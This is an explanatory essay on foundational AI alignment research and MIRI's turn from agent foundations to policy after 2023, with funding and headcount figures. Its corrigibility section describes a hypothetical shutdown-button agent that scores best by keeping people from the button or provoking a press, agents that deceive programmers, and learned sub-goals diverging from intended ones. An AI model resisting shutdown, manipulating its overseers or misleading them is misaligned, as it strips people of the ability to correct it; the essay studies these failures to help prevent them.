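# Foundational AI alignment research after 2023: what shrank, what continued and what changed

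## What was foundational alignment research before 2024?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Foundational alignment research seeks general theories of agents, concepts or learning before, or apart from, fixing any particular AI system. Its best-known branch is agent foundations, which studies decision-making, self-reference, self-modification and goals in idealised agents. Agent foundations developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit founded in 2000.

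Even a simple search program can meet the letter of a goal and miss its point. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which breeds designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own repeating signal. One of the winning designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) cite the case in *Corrigibility* and add a worry about future systems. An engineer can throw away a bad circuit, but a system with greater general intelligence than people might be able to interfere with attempts to switch it off or change it.

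Researchers disagreed about where to start. Prosaic alignment researchers assume that people will build advanced AI with roughly today's methods, and try to align those systems. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five practical research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems, including how to keep a system from causing harmful side effects when its objective leaves those effects out. A foundational researcher might instead ask, without reference to any existing system, what would justify any reasoner in trusting another reasoner much cleverer than itself.

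The case for prosaic work is that if powerful AI needs no fundamentally new ideas, researchers already know roughly what they will have to align and can start now. If it does need new ideas, the eventual systems will probably still share a lot with current ones. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning AI built without fundamentally new ideas was probably infeasible, and that a much deeper understanding of intelligence was a likelier route to safe AI. Defenders of prosaic work answered that nobody had a rigorous argument for infeasibility, which is a claim about every method anyone might ever try. That answer seems right, but one can want people to work on the theory without believing that other approaches are hopeless.

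In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, compare the difference between agent foundations and most other alignment research to the difference between science and engineering. They describe agent foundations as starting from curiosity and confusion and reasoning forward, while most alignment research starts from what a concrete system must do and reasons backward. MIRI's own research was divided in the same way. Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems, and MIRI adopted the name "agent foundations" partly to distinguish its older agenda from this one.

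### Embedded agency

Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, recommends Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* as the best introduction to the motivation for this research. *Embedded Agency* begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. For Alexei, choosing well means finding the action that scores highest under a function $f$ from actions to results, $\arg\max_a f(a)$.

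Theorists understand agents like Alexei well. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model AIXI describes such an agent when it does not know which game it is playing. AIXI considers every computable environment and assigns a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to the one produced by a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$, so simpler worlds count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. No computer can run AIXI, so none of the computable environments it considers can contain AIXI itself.

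Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to affect, which makes her an embedded agent. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. People are also embedded agents, as is any AI system that runs on a physical computer. Embedded agents have no equivalent of AIXI, which models an agent separate from its environment.

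An agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill might know its own workings well enough to be certain which it will take. The standard way to value an option is to average over what happens given that the agent takes it. But the agent gives the option it will not take a probability of zero, so the calculation requires dividing zero by zero. If it is certain that it will take the five, it has no sound way to work out that the ten would have been better. Adding a little uncertainty often fails to help. For example, an agent might be sure that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, expect a damaged agent to do badly, and so always turn left. Demski and Garrabrant take the puzzle as a sign that "what would happen if I did otherwise" has no adequate definition for an agent that is part of its own world, though they do not expect a future AI to choose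 the wrong bill.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that such an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. Under the standard causal theory, the agent asks which physical act would have the best results. The two questions can have different answers when something else runs or models the same procedure. Suppose an agent and her exact psychological twin, in separate rooms, must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects because her act cannot affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin does the same, so they get $1,000 each. A functional reasoner treats the two choices as one output computed twice, so she cooperates.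 Functional decision theory requires imagining that a fixed function returned a different output. Demski and Garrabrant list how to do that without contradiction as an open problem.

Emmy also has trouble forming beliefs. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of possible worlds and discards the ones that the evidence rules out. Emmy cannot fit even one complete world in her head, so her set doesn't include the true one. Theorists call this non-realizability. Many guarantees about Bayesian learning then no longer hold, and her beliefs may swing back and forth forever. She also lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what she already knows. Yet if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, ordinary probability theory requires her to be at least as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, because each statement is a logical consequence of the other.

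Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. They require, roughly, that no trading strategy a computer can run reasonably fast should earn unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited sum, and they give an algorithm that meets this condition. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, for instance, the algorithm learns to give about 10% to "the *n*th digit is a 7" for large *n*. It also learns to assign accurate probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, and avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Garrabrant and colleagues call the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".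 The algorithm wastes computation, does not choose which claims to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long.

### An example: trusting a successor

A hypothetical program runs a chemical plant and may take an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms $T$, that the action is safe. It can write a successor that follows the same rule from the same axioms but searches for plans a thousand times faster. Should it hand control of the plant to the successor?

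The program cannot check the successor's actions one at a time. If it could foresee them all, the successor would be no improvement. What it can do is read the successor's code and establish a general fact: the successor will take an action only if there is a proof from $T$ that the action is safe. What it needs to establish is that any action the successor takes *is* safe. Writing $\Box P$ for "there is a proof of $P$ from $T$", the missing step is

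$$\Box P \rightarrow P,$$

where $P$ says that a given action is safe. In words, if $T$ proves it, it is so. That looks like the least one could ask of a reasoner that relies on $T$.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the step. If $T$ can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for some statement $P$, then $T$ can prove $P$. So a program that could establish the missing step for every action in advance could also prove every action safe, including actions that blow up the plant. For its proofs to be reliable, the program cannot assume that proofs it has not seen have true conclusions, even if those proofs use its own axioms.

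There are workarounds, but they have drawbacks. The program can give its successor weaker axioms than its own, since a stronger theory can prove a weaker one trustworthy. But then each generation can prove less than its parent, and after finitely many generations a program can no longer justify trusting a successor. The program can instead trust its successor without a reason, but then it may put off a task forever because some later version can always do it. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found technical workarounds in 2013, though one of them leads a reasoner based on ordinary arithmetic to conclude that standard set theory is inconsistent. Demski and Garrabrant say that results of this type so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a "good enough" outcome rather than the best one.

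One objection to this work is that AI developers build neural networks, which do not run on axioms or proofs. Demski and Garrabrant agree, and say they are not imagining future AI systems written in formal logic. They argue that the basic concepts of agency fail for embedded agents, and that developers who build powerful systems on those concepts will be in a bad position. This is a reasonable defence, but if theorems cannot be tied directly to particular failures in particular systems, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the work is getting closer to being useful. Demski and Garrabrant also leave aside the long argument over whether AI safety needs these insights, and present the problems as an intellectual puzzle.

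### Corrigibility

The slower program's difficulty is also a practical one for people, who will have to hand work to systems whose reasoning they cannot check and would like to be able to take it back. Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite the default incentive to resist. This incentive exists even without malice, because an agent that maximises almost any quantity will get more of it by staying switched on. The corrigibility problem is to design an agent that is corrigible and still useful.

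They study a simplified version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not prevent or cause the press, should build only successors that also obey the button, and should otherwise do its job. A natural design scores the agent on its job if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. This design can fail because of how the two scores compare. Say the job is worth 10 points, the chance of a press is 50%, and the agent can give up one point of job performance to change that chance.

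| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Cut the chance of a press to 10% | Raise the chance of a press to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If shutdown is worth too few points, the agent scores highest by keeping people away from the button. If it is worth too many, the agent scores highest by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. The agent leaves the button alone only when the two scores are close, which here means that shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25 points. The less the agent gives up to change the chance of a press, the closer the scores have to be. Soares and colleagues prove the general form of the first two rows and give the third as a fix for their simple model.

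The fix assumes that the programmers can specify what a safe shutdown is, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. It also leaves the agent with no stake in the shutdown button, and so no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues reject adding penalties for deception, arguing that a clever enough agent would then search for ways to mislead its programmers that the penalty's definition does not cover. They would prefer an agent that never searches for ways to mislead its programmers at all. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements.

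Another part of the embedded picture moved more easily into prosaic work. An agent made of parts can contain parts that work against it. When a search process looks through a large enough space of programs for one that performs well, it may find one that pursues a goal of its own, and that goal need only have matched the intended one during the search. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproduction, but people want many other things. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant, developed this idea into an account of what might go wrong in machine learning, where training is such a search.

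### MIRI from 2000 to 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. After looking into it, he decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who would take the risks from AI seriously. Agent foundations became its main research focus in 2013, and most of the work described above came after that.

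In 2017 MIRI changed course again, starting projects that relied much more on hands-on programming and that it kept private by default. It described them in outline as a search for new low-level foundations for optimisation and for transparent parts of cognition, along with experiments on specific alignment problems. By 2020 MIRI was spending a little over $7.4 million a year, and these projects were its largest focus.

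In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, posted in December 2020, Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The project aimed to find workable foundations for an AI that people could align, without using gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which engineers train neural networks. Soares could not say whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They stopped partly because he thought the work was moving too slowly for the time left before artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people in all areas. MIRI published so little of the work that outsiders have no good way to check his judgment.

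Agent foundations was separate from the 2017 programme that failed. Both sought "foundations", a word whose scope is still disputed, but agent foundations was older, mostly public, and continued alongside the 2017 programme. The post that reports the failure also names two pieces of theory as the most interesting public work of the year. One is Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treats the boundary between agent and environment as dependent on how one divides up a situation. The other is infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, a framework for reasoning when the true environment may not be among the reasoner's hypotheses.

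A MIRI employee later made the same distinction in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. The employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that an ambitious research push had led to essentially nothing. The push sounds like the 2017 programme, although the employee dates it to 2020 and 2021. Because the praise comes from a colleague, it is somewhat less credible than the admission of failure.

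MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, while still giving some support to agent foundations and to attempts to rescue the 2017 work. Its leaders wrote at length about why they thought the outlook was poor. In 2022 they thought several ideas were worth funding but none justified committing the whole organisation to it, and they still thought so when they began to turn towards policy in 2023.

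By then, researchers outside MIRI's staff were also doing theoretical work. They included Paul Christiano, who was working at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him; Kosoy, who had a learning-theoretic programme; and John Wentworth, one of whose early posts appears on LessWrong's *Embedded Agency* page.

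## Why did MIRI give up most of its technical research?

MIRI's leaders turned away from technical research because they no longer expected anyone to solve alignment before companies built AI smarter than people. They thought they had a slightly better chance of getting governments to stop the companies. In a January 2024 strategy update, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, put policy and communications above research but said that research would continue. MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team that June.

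### The January 2024 strategy update

Bourgon's argument has roughly five steps:

1. AI smarter than people may be only a few years away, and building it with today's understanding would very likely cause human extinction.
2. Alignment research is very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent that.
3. An international agreement to halt work on such AI would prevent it for as long as the halt lasted.
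4. Governments are unlikely to agree to a halt, but after the events of 2023 a halt looks likelier than a technical solution.
5. So MIRI should put policy first, use communications to support it, and give research a lower priority.

Bourgon wrote that alignment researchers, including MIRI's own, had made little progress compared with what the problem required. He thought most of the field was working on questions other than the hardest ones, or assuming the hardest ones away. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were stronger than some people at MIRI had expected. Those people came to think it more plausible that developers could build a catastrophic system with few or no new algorithmic ideas, which would leave theorists less time.

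In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median answer was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52. MIRI had made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, so the typical respondent expected theorists to have about as much time ahead as they had already had. The case for giving up on that work therefore depended at least as much on MIRI's view that the first decade had achieved little as on how soon AGI was expected.

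The other half of the argument was that people outside the field had started to listen. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

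All this is good evidence that politicians would listen to the argument, but much weaker evidence that rival governments would sign and enforce a treaty. Bourgon himself wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments would not agree to a moratorium yet, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

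MIRI's choice between policy and research should depend on how much its staff can contribute to each, as well as on which is likelier to lead to safety. Its staff had spent most of their careers on mathematics and machine learning. Someone at MIRI objected to the shift on these grounds in a footnote to the update. The dissenter agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium and long term. They also wrote that MIRI should keep a substantial research focus and hire more empirical researchers.

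The dissenter wanted the research to shift towards supporting regulation, though, for example by working out what safety standards should measure. It would draw on agent foundations for theoretical frameworks. It would be written for regulators, governments' scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies, who might find technical evidence more convincing than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. The dissenter expected more from changing minds inside the companies and building a consensus among academics than from major regulation in the next one to three years.

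MIRI went on to adopt part of this programme. In its communications strategy, published later in 2024, it ranked technical governance research (how governments could verify and enforce limits on AI) alongside policy and communications and above technical alignment research. The dissenter's proposal to use agent foundations to help regulators seems to have been less successful.

Readers of the update mostly welcomed it, which worried one critic. The critic wrote that the people applauding probably had no political power, but some of them might have been useful for solving the technical problem. MIRI could fail to influence governments and still discourage people from doing technical research. Bourgon's argument leaves out this harm, which could be large because MIRI had done more than any other organisation to persuade people that the technical problem was worth their time.

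### The Agent Foundations team leaves

In January Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding the research team. MIRI repeated in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it would keep supporting "various technical research programs". In the June newsletter it announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers.

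Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and backed it within the organisation. According to the newsletter, AI had advanced so quickly that they had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time, and had turned to other things. The senior leaders considered keeping the team by redirecting its research or by making it an independent group funded by earmarked donations. MIRI would have been the group's fiscal sponsor, handling its money and legal duties. MIRI decided against both options and did not say why.

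Abram Demski, who had written *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, described the same events more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), saying that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Dealing with the decision and later applying for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. By August he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no new funding.

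The most likely explanation is the one in the newsletter, that the two people who had championed the work no longer believed in it enough. MIRI had been scaling back its alignment research since late 2020 for much the same reason. It was not short of money. In December 2024 it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, after spending less than planned. The sponsorship option would have cost it even less, since earmarked donations would have covered the team.

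### Who would use the time that a pause buys?

One reader of the June newsletter was surprised by the decision. The reader wrote that the benefit of a pause is that people can do something in particular with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor research on the problems it thinks they need to solve. The question is hard to dismiss because MIRI's website calls for AI development to stop until the alignment problem has been solved, a plan that requires somebody to solve it.

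Another commenter said the aim should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights. To illustrate how much the length matters, suppose that alignment requires 100 units of progress, that researchers make one unit a year, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is nine years away.

| Plan | Years available | Units per year | Total progress |
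|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, same research | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| No halt, twice the research | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Halt of 11 years, same research | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Halt of 11 years, five times the research | 20 | 5 | **100** |
| Halt of 91 years, same research | 100 | 1 | **100** |

If the shortfall is this large, doubling the research without a halt achieves almost nothing, which is roughly MIRI's view. A very long halt would be enough even if research never sped up, but no halt would be long enough if nobody did the research. A halt of a decade or so would help only if research also became much faster, and in that case it would matter a great deal whether trained researchers were ready when the halt began.

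MIRI wants a very long halt. A commenter in the same discussion thought that devoting all one's effort to a pause made sense only if the pause would be nearly complete and indefinite, and saw no clear way for governments to achieve that. Someone discussing the January update had made a similar point about brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. They argued that people could build up the research field from nothing during an indefinite pause, but should start beforehand if the pause would be limited or fragile. The same reasoning applies to alignment theory, and a limited or fragile pause seems much more likely.

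MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied to the surprised reader that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that he expected it to sponsor more. Its leaders did not collectively have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it, he wrote, although he thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI's main aims were now to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's understanding of the situation, but it remained open to alignment projects that looked valuable, whether or not a pause happened. Another commenter asked what sort of alignment work would qualify, and nobody from MIRI answered in the thread.

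Bensinger replied that MIRI doubted this particular research. That is consistent with believing that a pause needs research, but it leaves MIRI asking for time for research it could not yet describe.

Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason to be unenthusiastic. According to the January update, both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would use a long halt to make people smarter, for example by uploading human minds to computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people, so today's theorists would have little to contribute even then. Bourgon added that others at MIRI had different levels of hope in this. The surprised reader had anticipated the argument for waiting, and wrote that one would presumably still want to give the smarter successors as much earlier work as possible. That seems right unless the earlier work is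 likely to mislead them, which nobody at MIRI has claimed.

None of this means that MIRI had to house the research. One commenter initially thought the decision "a really bad move" and drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the theory should be ready in case AI systems became able to help with it. After talking to the team, the commenter came to support the decision, reasoning that a separate institution could raise money, control its budget and choose its research freely, rather than remain inside an organisation that had no hope in the work. Another commenter thought a split would help both parties, because MIRI could take more controversial positions and the researchers could seek money from funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

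These are good reasons for a separate institution, but none existed at the time of the announcement. The commenter who had changed sides was still trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship, and reported that the team had not settled on a leadership structure or an agenda. MIRI could have kept paying the researchers until they had another institution to join. Some theorists found support elsewhere that year. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, reported in mid-2024 that its US sister project had hired Alex Appel, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, as MIRI moved away from mathematical work.

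### Too slow or mistaken?

MIRI has said that agent foundations research is too slow, meaning that its results would help but will arrive after they are needed. People who cite MIRI's change of course as a verdict on theoretical research often confuse this with the judgment that the research is mistaken and would not help however long people worked on it. In the newsletter, MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and doubted only that more of it would produce significant results soon enough. In December 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research, both its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

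Organisations tend to be kind about colleagues they are letting go, so the praise is weak evidence. The first comment under the newsletter asked for a postmortem on the agent foundations work, which would have been useful. Without knowing which results disappointed Soares and Yudkowsky, outsiders cannot tell whether "too slow" was their only criticism or just the most polite one.

If MIRI gave up most of its technical research only because it thought there was too little time, new circumstances could change that conclusion even if the original reasoning was sound. A halt would give researchers longer. AI systems might also do some of the work, as the unpublished open letter suggested, and that possibility has become much more concrete since 2024. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), for example, mentions that an OpenAI model had solved a very well-known open mathematics problem associated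 with Paul Erdős. The speed at which people can do theory with pen and paper is therefore a weaker guide to how fast theory will progress. But the same systems also bring superintelligence closer, which offsets some of the benefit to theorists.

It is also unclear how far the verdict extends. In a later discussion on LessWrong, one participant cited MIRI's change of course as a reason to doubt other neglected approaches to AI safety, because MIRI's leaders had the experience to judge. Another agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI used to fund would probably not yield much, but objected to extending this to all theory. The objector was optimistic about several newer programmes:

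- natural abstractions, which asks whether different minds settle on the same high-level concepts;
- singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn;
- computational mechanics, which studies the structure a system needs in order to predict its inputs;
- work on agents with incomplete preferences, which do not rank every pair of options.

As far as the objector knew, Soares and Yudkowsky had only ever paid attention to the first of these.

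The objector has the stronger argument. Soares and Yudkowsky had watched agent foundations closely for a decade, so their loss of hope in it is evidence against it. They knew much less about programmes that other people had started recently and for different reasons. Bourgon's update did cover the entire field, since he wrote that his hope in *anyone* finding a technical solution in time had declined. But he based this on the progress made so far, which is weak evidence about work that has barely begun. Ruling out the newer programmes would require examining each one or arguing that no theory could mature in the time left.

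David Manheim had already defended mathematical safety work before the strategy update, in a 2023 post answering Yudkowsky's earlier remark that there was too little time for agent foundations to have a significant effect. He conceded that the research was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, and thought it would be foolish to neglect more urgent work for it. His first argument was that practical researchers often study problems that theorists identified years earlier. One example is the 2019 account, which Garrabrant helped to write, of how a trained system might acquire a goal of its own. This is a good reason to value past theory but a weaker reason to expect new theory to be as useful, since practical researchers can now look for problems in systems that already exist.

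Manheim's argument about time is stronger. He wrote that people who say researchers have only a few years are assuming that policy will fail. If policy succeeds, theory has longer to produce results. This applies especially to MIRI, because the halt it seeks would give slow research time to finish. If governments never agree to a halt, then on MIRI's own view neither the policy work nor the theory is likely to save anyone.

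He also argued that even good methods for aligning AI at about the human level might give people only a decade or two, because those methods could fail on systems far beyond that level. People would then need theory begun much earlier. He thought that paying the mathematicians to do theory would take little away from other work, because safety work on language models was no longer badly short of money and the mathematicians were less suited to that work than to theory.

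Finally, Manheim thought mathematical work was less likely than most safety research to help developers build more powerful AI. One reader who did such work was less sure, and wrote that thinking about agent foundations often led to ideas that seemed useful for building stronger systems, and that several had gone unpublished for more than a year for that reason. When someone asked whether language models could speed up the theoretical work, Manheim said he would rather see a pause on more capable models. He expected any system that could do this mathematics to help capabilities research at least as much.

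### MIRI since 2024

MIRI gave up most of its technical research without shrinking. It now spends about as much on communications and governance as it did on alignment research at its peak.

| Year | Spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million, the most in 2019–2024 | Alignment research |
| 2022 | $5.4 million, the least in 2019–2024 | Looking for better plans |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected that December) | Hiring for communications and governance |
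| 2025 | $7.1 million (estimated that December) | The book, media and policy work |
| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | The same, with more staff |

*MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* projects 2026 spending that includes $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Most of that research is now about governance. MIRI says it also supports "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", but doesn't give a figure.

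MIRI could pay for more alignment theory today if it wanted to. It had not run a fundraiser since 2019 when it asked for $6 million in December 2025, and it did not know how many of the donors who had funded its mathematics would fund advocacy. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised only $3.4 million, of which $1.6 million was a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About 350 people gave the rest. Returning donors were a minority of them but provided 62% of the money. In early 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together, these donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

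The largest product of the new strategy is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, although MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting it than it earned. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI reported that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. MIRI also wrote that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

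Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, questioned the pessimism behind MIRI's change of strategy. Yudkowsky first made his case in the 2000s, with hand-written programs in mind. Developers now train neural networks on enormous quantities of human writing, which might give the systems some human values, yet MIRI's conclusions haven't changed. A MIRI employee replied that the case had never depended on the type of system. Any AI powerful enough to do what people want would be extremely hard to make safe, the employee argued, and neural networks make this harder because nobody designs or understands their inner workings.

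That answer explains why the arrival of neural networks did not reassure MIRI. But an argument that applies to every possible design has to be very general, and the difficulty of aligning a system in practice surely depends partly on its design. MIRI's claim that alignment research is too slow needs an estimate of that difficulty, because how long alignment will take depends on it.

MIRI's other main effort is its Technical Governance Team. In a 2025 paper, the team compared four ways countries might respond to advanced AI and found that all but one carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). In the remaining one, countries develop the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, then probably use it to halt frontier work for a long time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,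 2025) contains draft terms for such a halt, under which people would keep access to current AI applications that are safe.

One critic of the draft agreed that a halt might need to last decades but did not think this was certain. If alignment proves solvable sooner, the critic argued, speeding up alignment research in the meantime could matter a lot, and a ban on AI research would be a mistake. The same disagreement arose over the Agent Foundations team. People who are confident that a halt must be very long see little harm in slowing research during it, while those who are unsure want the research to start now.

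Some of the governance work is quite technical. In 2026 MIRI's team published a study of whether developers could secretly get around a pause by spreading a training run over many sites. It also published work on limiting the connections between AI chips to verify that they are not being used for training. MIRI still employs people to work on hard technical problems, but these are now about how to stop AI development and how to catch anyone who continues it.

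The communications work has broadened too. In June 2026 MIRI announced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. It covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction, and MIRI hopes that readers who come for the other topics will keep reading about extinction. Around the same time, MIRI argued in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, that the US government should lead a global halt.

Events have supported Bourgon's bet that people would listen. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026 (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. By the autumn, MIRI could cite calls for a potential industry slowdown from the chief executives of AI companies and more than a thousand employees.

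Governments have moved much less. At a forum he hosted in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the threat, let alone of a treaty. An option to pause temporarily also falls far short of the halt that MIRI wants. If governments and companies eventually agree to a short slowdown, the world will need alignment researchers who can make good use of a few extra years.

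## Did the field shrink?

People who say that foundational alignment research shrank might mean that it has fewer researchers, makes up a smaller share of AI safety, or produces less. Agent foundations has lost paid positions since 2023 because MIRI closed its agent foundations team, and it has very probably become a smaller share of AI safety as the field has grown. Nobody has counted foundational researchers of all kinds well enough to tell whether their number fell, and there is no good evidence that they publish less.

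The available counts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on a subject count as one. Some counts are grouped by organisation and others by line of research.

### Counting by organisation

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations and research groups that do technical AI safety work. For each one McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the headcount. He arrives at 604 FTEs in 2025. He files four organisations under agent foundations:

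- MIRI, with 10 FTEs until its team closed in 2024;
- CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group, with 2;
- Dovetail, Alex Altair's group, with 5;
- Orthogonal, with 1.

McAleese also gives the year each organisation started and assumes it has always been its present size. Adding up the organisations open in each year gives the following totals.

| Year | Agent foundations FTEs | All technical FTEs | Share | Change in agent foundations |
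|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 | 108 | 9.3% | MIRI only |
| 2017 | 12 | 110 | 10.9% | CORAL starts |
| 2018–2019 | 12 | 134 | 9.0% | |
| 2020 | 12 | 154 | 7.8% | |
| 2021 | 12 | 264 | 4.5% | |
| 2022 | 17 | 386 | 4.4% | Dovetail starts |
| 2023 | 18 | 522 | 3.4% | Orthogonal starts |
| 2024, before closures | 18 | 605 | 3.0% | |
| 2024, after closures | 8 | 580 | 1.4% | MIRI's team closes |
| 2025 | 8 | 604 | 1.3% | |

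By these figures, agent foundations lost more than half its researchers in 2024, and MIRI accounts for the entire loss. But most of the fall in its share of the AI safety field came earlier. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of agent foundations researchers rose by half, but their share dropped from about 11% to about 3% because other kinds of safety research grew much faster.

The early rows are the least reliable. For example, McAleese enters Anthropic at 40 FTEs in every year since 2021, although it has grown a lot. A reader who had been around in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were doing this sort of work then, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. His tables give 386 technical FTEs for 2022, but he estimated about 300 at the time. By his newer method, the field grew by 56% between 2022 and 2025, rather than doubling as his two headline figures suggest.

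The same assumption exaggerates the fall in agent foundations. McAleese counts Dovetail as having 5 FTEs from 2022 onwards. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), Altair said it averaged 2 over 2024. If Dovetail was no bigger in 2023, agent foundations had at most 15 FTEs that year rather than 18.

A bigger problem is that the count mostly misses researchers who leave an organisation and carry on alone. McAleese gives a few individuals their own rows, but none of them is a former member of MIRI's team. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names eight people under agent foundations. Five were on the previous year's list for Altair's group. The other three, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Thane Ruthenis, don't seem to fit into any of McAleese's agent foundations rows. Demski had been on the MIRI team, so at least one of the ten lost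 posts did not remove a researcher from the field.

The counts show that ten salaried posts in agent foundations ended, but not how many of the ten people stopped doing the research. The area would still have 18 researchers if all ten had carried on full-time, and 8 if none had.

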